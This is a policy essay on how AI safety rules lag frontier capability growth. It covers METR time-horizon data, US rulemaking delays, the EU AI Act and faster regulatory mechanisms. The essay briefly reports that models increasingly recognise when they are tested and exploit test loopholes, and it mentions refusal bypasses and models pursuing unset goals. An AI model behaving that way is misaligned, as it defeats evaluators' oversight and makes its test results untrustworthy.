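# Regulatory lag behind frontier AI: how safety requirements are kept up to date

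## Why AI safety rules go out of date, and how to measure the delay

Regulatory lag is the delay between a change in what AI systems can do and the date a legal requirement reflecting that change takes effect. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new ones months apart, while laws, agency rules and technical standards usually take years to write or amend. By the time a safety requirement takes effect, developers may already have replaced the models it was written for.

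To shorten the delay, a legislature can let an executive body amend parts of a law, leave the technical detail to a standards committee, rely on a voluntary code, require developers to follow safety documents that they write themselves, or license private firms to check the developers. A more radical proposal is a consolidated project, a single national or international organisation that would develop frontier AI in place of competing companies. Its safety rules would be internal policy, which its leadership could revise continuously without waiting for a legislature or a committee.

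### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Writers on law and technology call the difficulty of keeping rules current the pacing problem. Larry Downes described it in his 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption*: technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Some of the delay is deliberate. *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Karanai Margan's article for the American Academy of Actuaries, gives two good reasons for regulators to wait. Early rules may stifle a technology that is still developing, and regulators who act too soon may waste effort on a product that never finds a market. Regulators also like to write a rule once and then leave it alone, which adds to the delay. These delays did little harm when technologies took decades to spread, but AI, in Karanai Margan's account, changes so fast that a rule can be irrelevant on the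 day it takes effect.

David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can steer it easily, but nobody can yet foresee the harm. By the time the harm is plain, people and firms depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. Because of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, legislating earlier is not a simple cure for the pacing problem, since an early rule may well target the wrong thing. Collingridge recommended keeping decisions easy to correct. He favoured decentralised decision-making, technologies that develop in small steps, and arrangements that let people learn quickly from mistakes that do little damage. For a rule-maker, this means revising rules often.

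Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe the same problem for general-purpose AI and call it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers can entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The report drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries, and it makes no policy recommendations. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, in which developers explain which risks they test for and how they will respond to the results. Most such efforts remain voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into legal requirements.

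### The steps of the delay

Six things have to happen before a new capability changes what developers must do. Somebody notices that models can do something new, and a public body decides that this calls for a rule. Officials draft the rule, and a legislature, agency or committee adopts it. The rule starts to apply, often well after adoption, and developers then need time to comply.

Even noticing what a new model can do is difficult. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, needs at least one to two weeks of calendar time to run its main evaluation on a new model. It also has limited staff and skips some releases. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a score. Bengio and colleagues say testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise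 when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Reviews can take months even when the reviewer has inside access to a company. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had in mid-July. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research with the help of non-public data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates METR's work at the company from 12 August to 29 October. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A finding of plausibility is a weak basis for a law, and this one came nearly four months after the date of the models it covered.

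Deciding to act adds further delays. When a technology affects several industries, several agencies have to settle which of them is responsible for it. Karanai Margan also describes companies that grow as fast as they can while the law is unclear, so that their users will defend them when a regulator steps in. Under the ordinary American procedure, an agency can then take many months or years to draft a first public proposal, which it revises after receiving comments. Legislators usually set a later date for the rules to apply so that firms can prepare, and models keep changing during that interval while the text stays fixed.

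Latency is the time from the evidence a requirement is based on to the day the requirement applies. It includes deciding on the requirement, drafting it, adopting it and waiting for it to apply. It excludes the months before anyone noticed the capability and any time developers take to comply, which add to the total delay.

One popular remedy is to replace periodic oversight with constant monitoring. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga argue in *Agile AI governance*, a World Economic Forum article, that the most serious operational risks emerge after deployment, as systems adapt and interact, so governance should run continuously. Banifatemi is an executive at Cognizant, whose monitoring product the article uses as an example. Constant monitoring could help regulators notice problems sooner, but they would still have to decide whether to change the rules, then draft and adopt the changes, unless the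 law already specified what action a given test result requires.

### How fast capabilities grow

The best-known measure of the pace is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models with tools that let them work through many steps. METR then fits a curve to predict an agent's chance of success from the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. Task length here is a measure of difficulty, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much sooner than a human would.

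*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists the main steps on METR's chart. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do tasks of about four minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours in February 2026. The twelve-hour estimate was double the one for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier.

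METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave the possible faster rate as a doubling every four months. METR published the newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the update's main numbers from The Information, a technology news site: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Because the 3.6-month figure is second-hand, four months is the safer round number for the recent pace, with seven months as the slower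 long-run alternative.

The time horizons of individual models are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little to set an upper limit. The doubling time is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. A systematic error in those times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the check did not cover.

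Data on real work pose a more serious challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about tasks inside their own companies. Naam estimates that AI can complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google with 80% success, and tasks of 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment of his own. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives lengths 41 and 33 times as great, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts.

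OpenAI's data look different at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task that agents complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Growth may be much slower for work that has to succeed four times out of five, and no single doubling time fits both.

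The pace also appears to be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, including results for unreleased models. According to Infobae, its central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions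 make METR's work harder to check, but argued that full disclosure would show competitors how to go faster. METR also warned that its index favours easily verified tasks and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

New models arrive faster than these measurements do. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Three days later, METR published its update with the results for GPT-6 Astra. The leading models also score close together on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software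 engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By Naam's rule of thumb, about five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, so less than a doubling separated first place from third.

### What goes out of date in a rule

A rule's scope, its requirements and the evidence behind it can each go out of date while the others remain sound. The scope determines which models the rule covers, often through a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which the rule applies to a model. It goes out of date when models outside it become as capable as those the drafters had in mind. A list of required safeguards goes out of date when better ones appear, or when models and their users learn to get around the old ones.

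The tests that count as evidence can go out of date quickly, as METR's own tasks show. METR (2026) released an enlarged task set at the end of January and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. On 8 May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. The tasks had become too easy for the strongest models in a little over three months. If a law had named them as the official test in January, developers would by the summer have been paying to run a test that could no longer rank the models the law covered. METR could change its tasks on its own, and the November update added longer and more open-ended ones, but changing a test written into a statute would have required the legislature to act.

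How quickly a rule goes out of date also depends on its wording. A fixed requirement names a number, test or measure and stays the same until someone amends it. An open-ended duty, such as an obligation to apply "state of the art" protection, can change in content without amendment. Karanai Margan draws a similar line between prescriptive rules, which leave nothing to interpretation, and flexible rules, which set an outcome or a principle and let firms choose how to meet it. The two distinctions don't fully match, because a rule that sets a numerical target but leaves the method open is flexible in Karanai Margan's sense, even though its target is fixed and goes out of date like any other number.

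Open-ended duties leave firms less certain about what is required, and a principle-based rule works only if the regulator can trust firms to apply it in good faith. Less obviously, these duties can also go out of date. The meaning of "state of the art" changes only when someone reinterprets it, and the first to do so is normally the developer, whose costs depend on the answer. If no regulator or court revisits the question, the duty keeps its old meaning in practice, so its real age is the time since the last enforceable interpretation.

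### A measure of the delay

For fixed requirements the ageing is easy to calculate. Let L be the latency and R the review interval, the time between one revision of a requirement and the next, both in months. On the day a requirement first applies, its evidence is L months old. The evidence goes on ageing until the next revision applies R months later, by which time it is L + R months old. If revisions keep to their schedule, the average age is L + R/2. A capability that doubles every d months has meanwhile grown by a factor of

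2^(age/d)

Suppose a public body achieves a latency of nine months and a review interval of 24 months, which matches the two-year review of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its evidence is then 21 months old on average and 33 months old at worst. With a doubling time of four months, the average age corresponds to 5.25 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 38 (2 to the power 5.25). The worst age corresponds to 8.25 doublings, or a factor of about 300. If an organisation can instead revise its own rules every three months using evidence one month old, the factor at the same doubling time is about 1.5 on average and 2 at worst.

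| Latency L | Review interval R | Doubling time d | Growth at the mean age | Growth at the worst age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 24 months | 4 months | 38 times (21 months) | 300 times (33 months) |
| 9 months | 24 months | 7 months | 8 times | 26 times |
| 9 months | 24 months | 12 months | 3.4 times | 6.7 times |
| 1 month | 3 months | 4 months | 1.5 times (2.5 months) | 2 times (4 months) |
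| 1 month | 3 months | 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |

The rows with doubling times of 12 and seven months allow for the views of critics such as Naam. Even if useful ability doubles only once a year, a two-year review cycle leaves requirements several doublings behind at the end of each interval. With a quarterly cycle, the choice of doubling time makes little difference. Long delays also magnify errors in the estimate. If the doubling time is 10% above or below four months, the figure for the longer delay changes from 300 to about 180 or 575, while the figure for the shorter delay changes only from 2 to 1.9 or 2.2. An authority with a slow procedure therefore needs a much better forecast than one with a fast procedure.

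The average growth over the time a requirement applies is higher than the growth at its average age, because the last months before a revision add far more to the average than the first months do. For the nine-and-24-month requirement, the growth factor is about 72 when averaged over every day it applies, compared with 38 at its average age.

By this formula, each month cut from the latency lowers the average age by a month, and each month cut from the review interval lowers it by half a month. Halving the review interval from 24 months to 12 brings the average age down to 15 months and the growth to about 13 times. Cutting the latency from nine months to three lowers the average by the same amount but lowers the worst case by less.

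### Limits of the measure

The factor of 38 refers to the length of tasks, most of them in software, and does not mean 38 times the danger. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar and no guide to reliability. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that a program scores every task, agents never have to deal with other agents, mistakes seldom have consequences, and the group of people who supplied the human times was small and unrepresentative. METR concedes much of this. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different absolute levels, and worse performance on messier tasks. Its November update included work that calls for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation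 useful. The formula uses only the doubling time, so objections to the level of the horizon mostly don't affect it, but Naam's objection to the rate of growth does.

Danger also tends to increase in steps. For example, a model either can or cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, and a single release can cross that threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out such help. A requirement that is one doubling old may therefore have missed a crossing, while one that is five doublings old may have missed nothing important. The factor is best read as how much room models have had to cross a threshold unnoticed.

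The formula is meant for thresholds, named tests and prescribed safeguards. Many other duties hardly go out of date. A developer's duty to report serious incidents, or not to retaliate against whistleblowers, means much the same whatever the latest model can do, so a law made up mainly of such duties can go unrevised for years with little harm.

A low latency also doesn't show that a requirement is good, since whoever can tighten a rule every three months can loosen it just as often. Faster updates also leave less time to gather evidence. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks with the company's cooperation, so a latency of one month would leave no time for a similar assessment.

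## How long laws and agency rules take, and the faster procedures that exist

Nine months from evidence to application would be fast for an American safety rule. Congress usually passes a statute that gives an agency authority over a subject, and the agency then writes the detailed requirements as rules with the force of law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comment and then publish a final version, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The faster procedures mostly drop or postpone some of these steps.

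### What each step of an American rule is for

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) traced 16 rules through four agencies and described three phases common to all of them. In the first, staff gather data, decide whether the problem needs a rule and sketch the options. This phase has no fixed length, and officials told GAO that staff had sometimes worked on an issue for years before the rulemaking officially began. This early work lowers the risk of regulating the wrong thing, one of the two problems in Collingridge's dilemma.

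In the second phase, lawyers, economists and technical staff draft the proposal and analyse its effects. Executive Order 12866 (1993) requires agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, and to show that the benefits justify the costs. This would be difficult for frontier AI, because much of the benefit would come from preventing disasters that have never happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are. White House guidance from 2003 nevertheless calls for a formal probability analysis when a rule's annual effect exceeds $1 billion.

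The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, then reviews significant drafts, normally within 90 days, and reviews them again before they become final. It checks each draft against the president's priorities and the work of other agencies. Twelve of the 16 rules went through this review and ten of them changed, four in the regulatory text itself. One change required makers of dietary supplements to keep reserve samples for two years instead of three. The four rules that were not reviewed came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was exempt as an independent commission. An executive order of February 2025 has since extended the review to such commissions.

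Once the proposal is published, the public can comment on it. In the third phase, the agency considers the comments and either changes the rule or explains why it hasn't. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an August report on rules that skipped this step, lists the usual benefits of public participation: better rules, fair treatment of the people affected and political accountability. Comments could be unusually valuable for frontier AI because developers hold much of the evidence, although they also choose which evidence to submit.

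A final rule ordinarily takes effect at least 30 days after publication. For a major rule the wait is 60 days, and Congress can reject the rule by passing a resolution. Opponents can also sue, and a court can set a rule aside if the agency ignored important evidence or exceeded its authority under the statute. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Judicial review protects firms from arbitrary rules, but it also gives agencies a reason to build an extensive record before publishing a rule, and a lawsuit can leave a finished rule in doubt long after its official effective date.

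### Measured durations

The 16 rules that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed took just over four years on average from initiation to final publication. The shortest took about a year and the longest nearly 14. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) averaged just over one year, the Department of Transportation just over three, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) five and a half, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seven. GAO drew the rules at random from the significant rules that selected offices had finished between January 2006 and May 2008, and warned that the sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. The start dates are the agencies' best estimates.

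For most of the 16 rules, writing the proposal took at least as long as all the later steps combined, so skipping public comment would have left at least half the delay. A rule's size and complexity explained less of the delay than one might expect, and some smaller rules took as long as major ones. Management priorities also affected timing, because staff put a rule aside when Congress or a new administration gave them something more urgent.

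The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows how hard it is to speed up rulemaking by reorganising. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) covered 76 significant FAA rules. The agency completed 29 of them between fiscal years 1995 and 2000, taking a median of about two and a half years, but six took ten years or more. Much of the delay came before the official start. For a quarter of the 20 congressional mandates that GAO examined, the FAA took at least five years to begin work. In 1998 the agency set up a steering committee, wrote a manual and set target times, but median times then rose. The FAA produced a proposal within its 450-day target in 47% of projects in the three years before the reform and 19% in the three years after.

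Other estimates of how long rules take vary with the rules they include. A study of the FDA's most important rules of 2000–12 found a median of 7.3 years, including the work before the proposal (reported by Medical Xpress, 2014). Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), which uses more than 20 years of entries from the government's twice-yearly agenda of planned rules, found that economically significant rules took 2.4 years on average over the whole period. The average was 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 years for those finished in the first part of 2016. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration averaged 12.5 years, and its silica dust standard took more than 19.

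Public Citizen campaigns for stronger regulation. American Action Forum, a think tank that argues against it, has accused Public Citizen of using arbitrary timelines and inaccurate agenda data analysis in a separate report on rules that agencies rush out at the end of a presidency. That criticism is still a reason to treat the averages as approximate.

*Agency Delay* (Hickey 2018), a Congressional Research Service report, cites two studies with shorter averages, one of 511 days and the other of about 18 months. In the second study, half of all rules took 13 months or less, and a quarter took 41 months or more. These samples probably contain more routine rules. A first safety rule for frontier AI would be new, expensive and contested, so it would more likely fall in the slowest quarter than near the 13-month median.

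METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, would double almost seven times during a four-year rulemaking at the slower seven-month rate and 12 times at the four-month rate. It would grow by a factor of about 116 in the first case and about 4,100 in the second. Even over the SEC's average of about a year, it would grow by a factor of three to eight.

### The EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

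The European Union's legislature itself wrote most of the duties in the AI Act, and the process took about as long as a slow American agency rule does.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position | 26 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on the main terms | 32 |
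| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start to apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 63 |

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and contained no separate duties for models that can serve many uses. Member states had begun to discuss general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared. Their joint position, adopted a week after ChatGPT's release, left the details to a later Commission measure. By June 2023 the subject had become urgent, and Parliament added duties for the makers of what it called foundation models.

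The December compromise turned these additions into a chapter on general-purpose models. All providers must document their models, though the requirements are lighter for open-source ones. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk.

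The Act could cover ChatGPT because Parliament had not yet voted on the text when OpenAI released the chatbot. If the release had come two years later, the EU would have needed either an amendment or a broad reading of a text written for something else. Even with this lucky timing, the new duties first applied 20 months after the agreement, and the Commission could not impose fines until 32 months after it.

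GPT-4 was still the strongest widely available model when the negotiators settled the terms, and GPT-5 came out in the month the duties first applied. Between those two models, the time horizon measured by METR grew 45-fold. By the release of Claude Opus 4.6, half a year before enforcement could begin, it had grown 180-fold since GPT-4. Other parts of the Act will apply even later, because amendments in 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems.

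### Faster routes in American law

An American agency can skip the proposal and the comment period if it has "good cause" to find them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It then publishes an interim final rule, which takes effect before any public comment, and usually invites comments afterwards. Between January 2013 and January 2025, agencies published 1,177 major rules. According to GAO's 2026 report, 116 of these were interim final rules with no earlier proposal, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of them (71%). Most of the rest relied on other exceptions or on statutes that waived the procedure. Congress, for example, told the Small Business Administration to issue its pandemic loan rules without notice.

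The pandemic accounts for much of the total. Agencies issued 45 major rules by an expedited route in 2020, compared with between two and ten in ordinary years. Working faster reduced the analysis behind the rules. Of the 55 interim rules responding to COVID-19, 18 included information on economic effects, compared with 38 of the 41 issued before the emergency. Agencies asked for comments on all but one of the 116 rules but never followed 64 of them with a final rule, so a rule can remain as the agency first wrote it.

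The good cause exception suits an agency that has to respond to something sudden, such as an epidemic or a newly discovered danger in one model. It fits steady progress in frontier AI less well, because an agency that expects models to improve every few months may struggle to persuade a court that each improvement is an emergency. GAO recorded agencies' claims of good cause without judging whether they were sound. The exception can also be used to remove rules. A presidential memorandum of April 2025 directed agencies to use it, where the law allows, to repeal rules without notice and comment.

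Agencies can also use a direct final rule, a shortcut meant for routine matters. The agency announces that the rule will take effect on a certain date, but normally has to withdraw it if anyone submits an adverse comment. GAO found 12 major direct final rules in 12 years, 11 of them energy and water efficiency standards with a special statutory basis. A requirement that costs AI developers money would be unlikely to pass without objection.

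Congress can also set a deadline, often of 12 to 24 months, and does so for about 8% of rulemakings. Hickey cites a study of rules from 1988 to 2003 in which agencies met only 27% of their deadlines, although deadlines still made rulemaking about 100 days faster on average. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA missed its deadline for 256 of 338 required actions. People harmed by a delay can sue, but a court can only order the agency to act, not tell it what to write. The EPA agreed in 2009 to update its standards for lead dust, then did nothing for eight years until a court gave it 90 days to produce a proposal.

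Some statutes go further and include "hammer" provisions, which specify what happens if the agency is late. A 1984 law on hazardous waste would have banned certain disposal methods unless the EPA issued rules for them in time. Under the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, the FDA's proposed rules would become binding if it had not issued final ones within 24 months. The FDA habitually missed deadlines but substantially met this one. The case study that Hickey cites found that, in doing so, the FDA neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably spent too little time on some scientific questions.

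Guidance is the fastest route. An agency can publish its interpretation of a law, or a statement of policy, without notice and comment, and can revise it at any time. Guidance does not bind firms by itself, so its force depends on a duty elsewhere in the law. It is well suited to explaining an open-ended duty. If a statute required developers to use state-of-the-art protection, an agency could explain every quarter which measures it expects, and a court would settle any dispute over whether the explanation fits the statute.

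### Standing duties that refer to a changing list

In several fields, lawmakers or regulators avoid rewriting the rules by creating a duty once, through the slow procedure, and tying it to a list or series of orders that an authority can update quickly.

In aviation, Part 39 of the FAA's regulations sets the standing duty by forbidding anyone to operate a product that does not comply with an applicable airworthiness directive. The FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in one product and expects the same condition in others of the same design. In an emergency, it sends the directive straight to operators and relies on good cause to skip the comment period. The FAA's ordinary significant rules took a median of two and a half years, but when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight on 5 January 2024, the agency grounded the affected aircraft for inspection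 the next day.

Federal computer security has a similar arrangement. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 lets the Department of Homeland Security issue binding directives to civilian agencies. A November 2021 directive requires those agencies to fix every software flaw in a catalogue that the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains. The default deadlines were two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones. CISA added Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software, on 10 December 2021, a day after it became public, and gave agencies until 24 December to fix it. A flaw qualifies for the catalogue only if it has an official identifier and a clear remedy, such as a patch, and there is reliable evidence that attackers are using it.

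Chemists get around drug bans by slightly altering a banned molecule to produce a legal one. Since 1984 the Controlled Substances Act has allowed the Attorney General to place a substance temporarily in Schedule I, the strictest category, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The order can take effect 30 days after a public notice. It lasts two years, with one possible extension of a year, while officials complete the fuller scientific and medical evaluation required for permanent scheduling. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used this power against a whole class of substances related to fentanyl, 39 days after its notice. Congress then extended the order several times and made it permanent only in July 2025.

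The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, could once amend its 1960 convention on safety at sea only if two-thirds of the member governments expressly accepted the change. The amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 never received enough acceptances to take effect. Under the 1974 convention, an amendment to most technical rules counts as accepted after a set period, normally at least one year, unless objections come from more than a third of the governments or from governments whose fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. The amendment takes effect six months after acceptance. In response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IMO adopted a code on ship and port security in December 2002, and the code took effect in July 2004.

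| Standing duty | Who updates it | Time until an update binds | What the authority needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness directives | FAA | About a day in an emergency | An unsafe condition in a known design, and an inspection, repair or restriction that deals with it |
| Catalogue of exploited flaws | CISA | At once, with two weeks as the default time to fix a recent flaw | Evidence of attacks and a clear remedy |
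| Temporary drug scheduling | DEA, for the Attorney General | At least 30 days | An imminent hazard; the remedy is a ban |
| Technical rules for ships | IMO member governments | Normally at least 18 months | Agreement on a text, then too few objections |

The three American procedures are quick because the authority can identify a particular hazard and already has a remedy, so officials don't have to work out what safety requires. The IMO's procedure, which saves time by counting silence as consent, doesn't require a known defect but is much slower.

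### Whether frontier AI meets the condition

Some problems with frontier models resemble defects that can be patched. A security researcher may find a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, or a stolen password may expose the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer can often respond within days. Hosted models are even easier to repair than aircraft, because the developer runs every copy and can change them all at once. A law could require developers to fix listed weaknesses by a deadline, much as federal agencies must do with listed software flaws. Models with published weights would be the exception, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

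These faster procedures are poorly suited to the more serious AI risks. CISA waits for evidence of attacks, and the FAA usually acts on a failure that has already occurred. Many proposed AI requirements are meant to prevent the first catastrophe, so an authority would have to act on test results, such as METR's finding that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. That is much weaker evidence than a hole in a fuselage. An airworthiness directive also assumes that a fault in one aircraft will recur in others of the same design. A new frontier model is closer to a new design, so it may lack its predecessor's faults and have different ones.

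There is also not always a remedy. Developers can filter a model's answers or restrict who may use it, but nobody knows how to reliably fix a model that sometimes pursues goals its users did not set. Aviation shows what can happen when an authority issues a quick order without a real fix. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond if the aircraft's software pushed the nose down. The directive did not change the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the FAA did not approve a redesign until November 2020, two years after the first crash.

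Governments can always stop or restrict the use of a model. The closest parallel is temporary drug scheduling, because the authority only has to identify the hazard and can study it while the ban is in force. The United States has already tried something similar with AI. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

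The government clearly can act as fast as developers release models when it wants to. But these restrictions came from a law written for another purpose, and their end was negotiated informally. Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, two legal scholars cited by Ramzanali and Lenhart, consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules. A power modelled on drug scheduling could avoid some of these faults by requiring published reasons, a notice period and an expiry date, but it would only pause a model. Someone would still have to write the safety requirements the developer must meet to get the pause lifted.

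### An expert agency or expiry dates

As of early December 2026, Congress appears not to have passed a law that sets binding safety requirements for frontier models. Ramzanali and Lenhart, writing on 2 December, list mandatory testing before release and support for independent evaluation among the ideas policymakers have suggested. Several states have passed their own laws.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. They argue that Washington has built up "regulatory debt" by stretching laws made for other industries to cover new technology. They adapt the term from "technical debt", the extra work that builds up when programmers patch old code rather than rebuild it. The agency would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency. It would also deal with competition and data protection, because AI companies depend on cloud computing, search engines and app stores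 that Congress never properly regulated. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now, but consider them far too narrow.

A new agency with a permanent expert staff would shorten the earliest parts of the delay, because it could follow new models closely and nobody would need to argue over which agency was responsible. The later parts would shrink much less. The agency would still have to propose rules, take comments, send the rules through White House review and defend them in court, as the EPA and the FDA do with their own expert staffs. Under *Loper Bright*, a broad but vague grant of authority would also leave judges to decide what the agency may require. To keep pace with frontier models, the agency would need more than expertise, such as the power to issue temporary orders or to update a list that a standing duty refers to.

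*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues instead that the law should wait, because policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by delaying too long. Businesses and professions come to depend on a statute, so it stays in place even when it works badly, and a large state's mistakes can spread to the rest of the country. California's flammability rule for furniture, for example, became in effect a national standard, and manufacturers filled sofas with flame retardants before people recognised that the chemicals might be toxic. Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most harms to the common law, under which judges apply general standards such as reasonable care to each new set of facts.

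Courts can adapt old principles to new products without waiting for a legislature, but they do so after somebody has suffered harm and brought a case. That may be acceptable for defamation or a faulty vehicle, but a later judgment is little help after a catastrophe that no company could pay for. Dickinson and Frazier answer that slowness can be a virtue when the alternative is to lock in a mistake, and they accept targeted, temporary statutes where truly novel risks emerge. The furniture example supports their case against fixed requirements, since the California rule prescribed a particular flame test. It is weaker evidence against a duty to report incidents or publish test results, which would do little damage if it proved unnecessary.

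Dickinson and Frazier suggest three devices for legislators who insist on acting. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. A sunrise clause delays a law until some condition is met, such as an agency having the staff to enforce it. A required retrospective review checks whether the law reduced the harm it was meant to. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians will use any of these, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision.

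A sunset clause limits how long a law can go without review, but the legislature can meet the deadline by renewing the old text. Congress did roughly this with the fentanyl order for more than five years. A sunrise clause would keep requirements from taking effect before the agency can enforce them, but it would lengthen the delay and give opponents an incentive to keep the agency understaffed so that the requirements never take effect.

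If nobody acts by a set date, a sunset clause ends the requirement, while a hammer clause can impose a strict default, such as a ban on releasing models above a certain capability until the agency updates its rules. Agencies often miss their deadlines, so legislators should expect the default to apply sometimes. Dickinson and Frazier can accept a lapse because they think a bad rule does more damage than a missing one. Someone who expects the next generation of models to be dangerous would choose the strict default, even though a late agency might then delay a harmless product.

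## Thresholds that decide which models are covered

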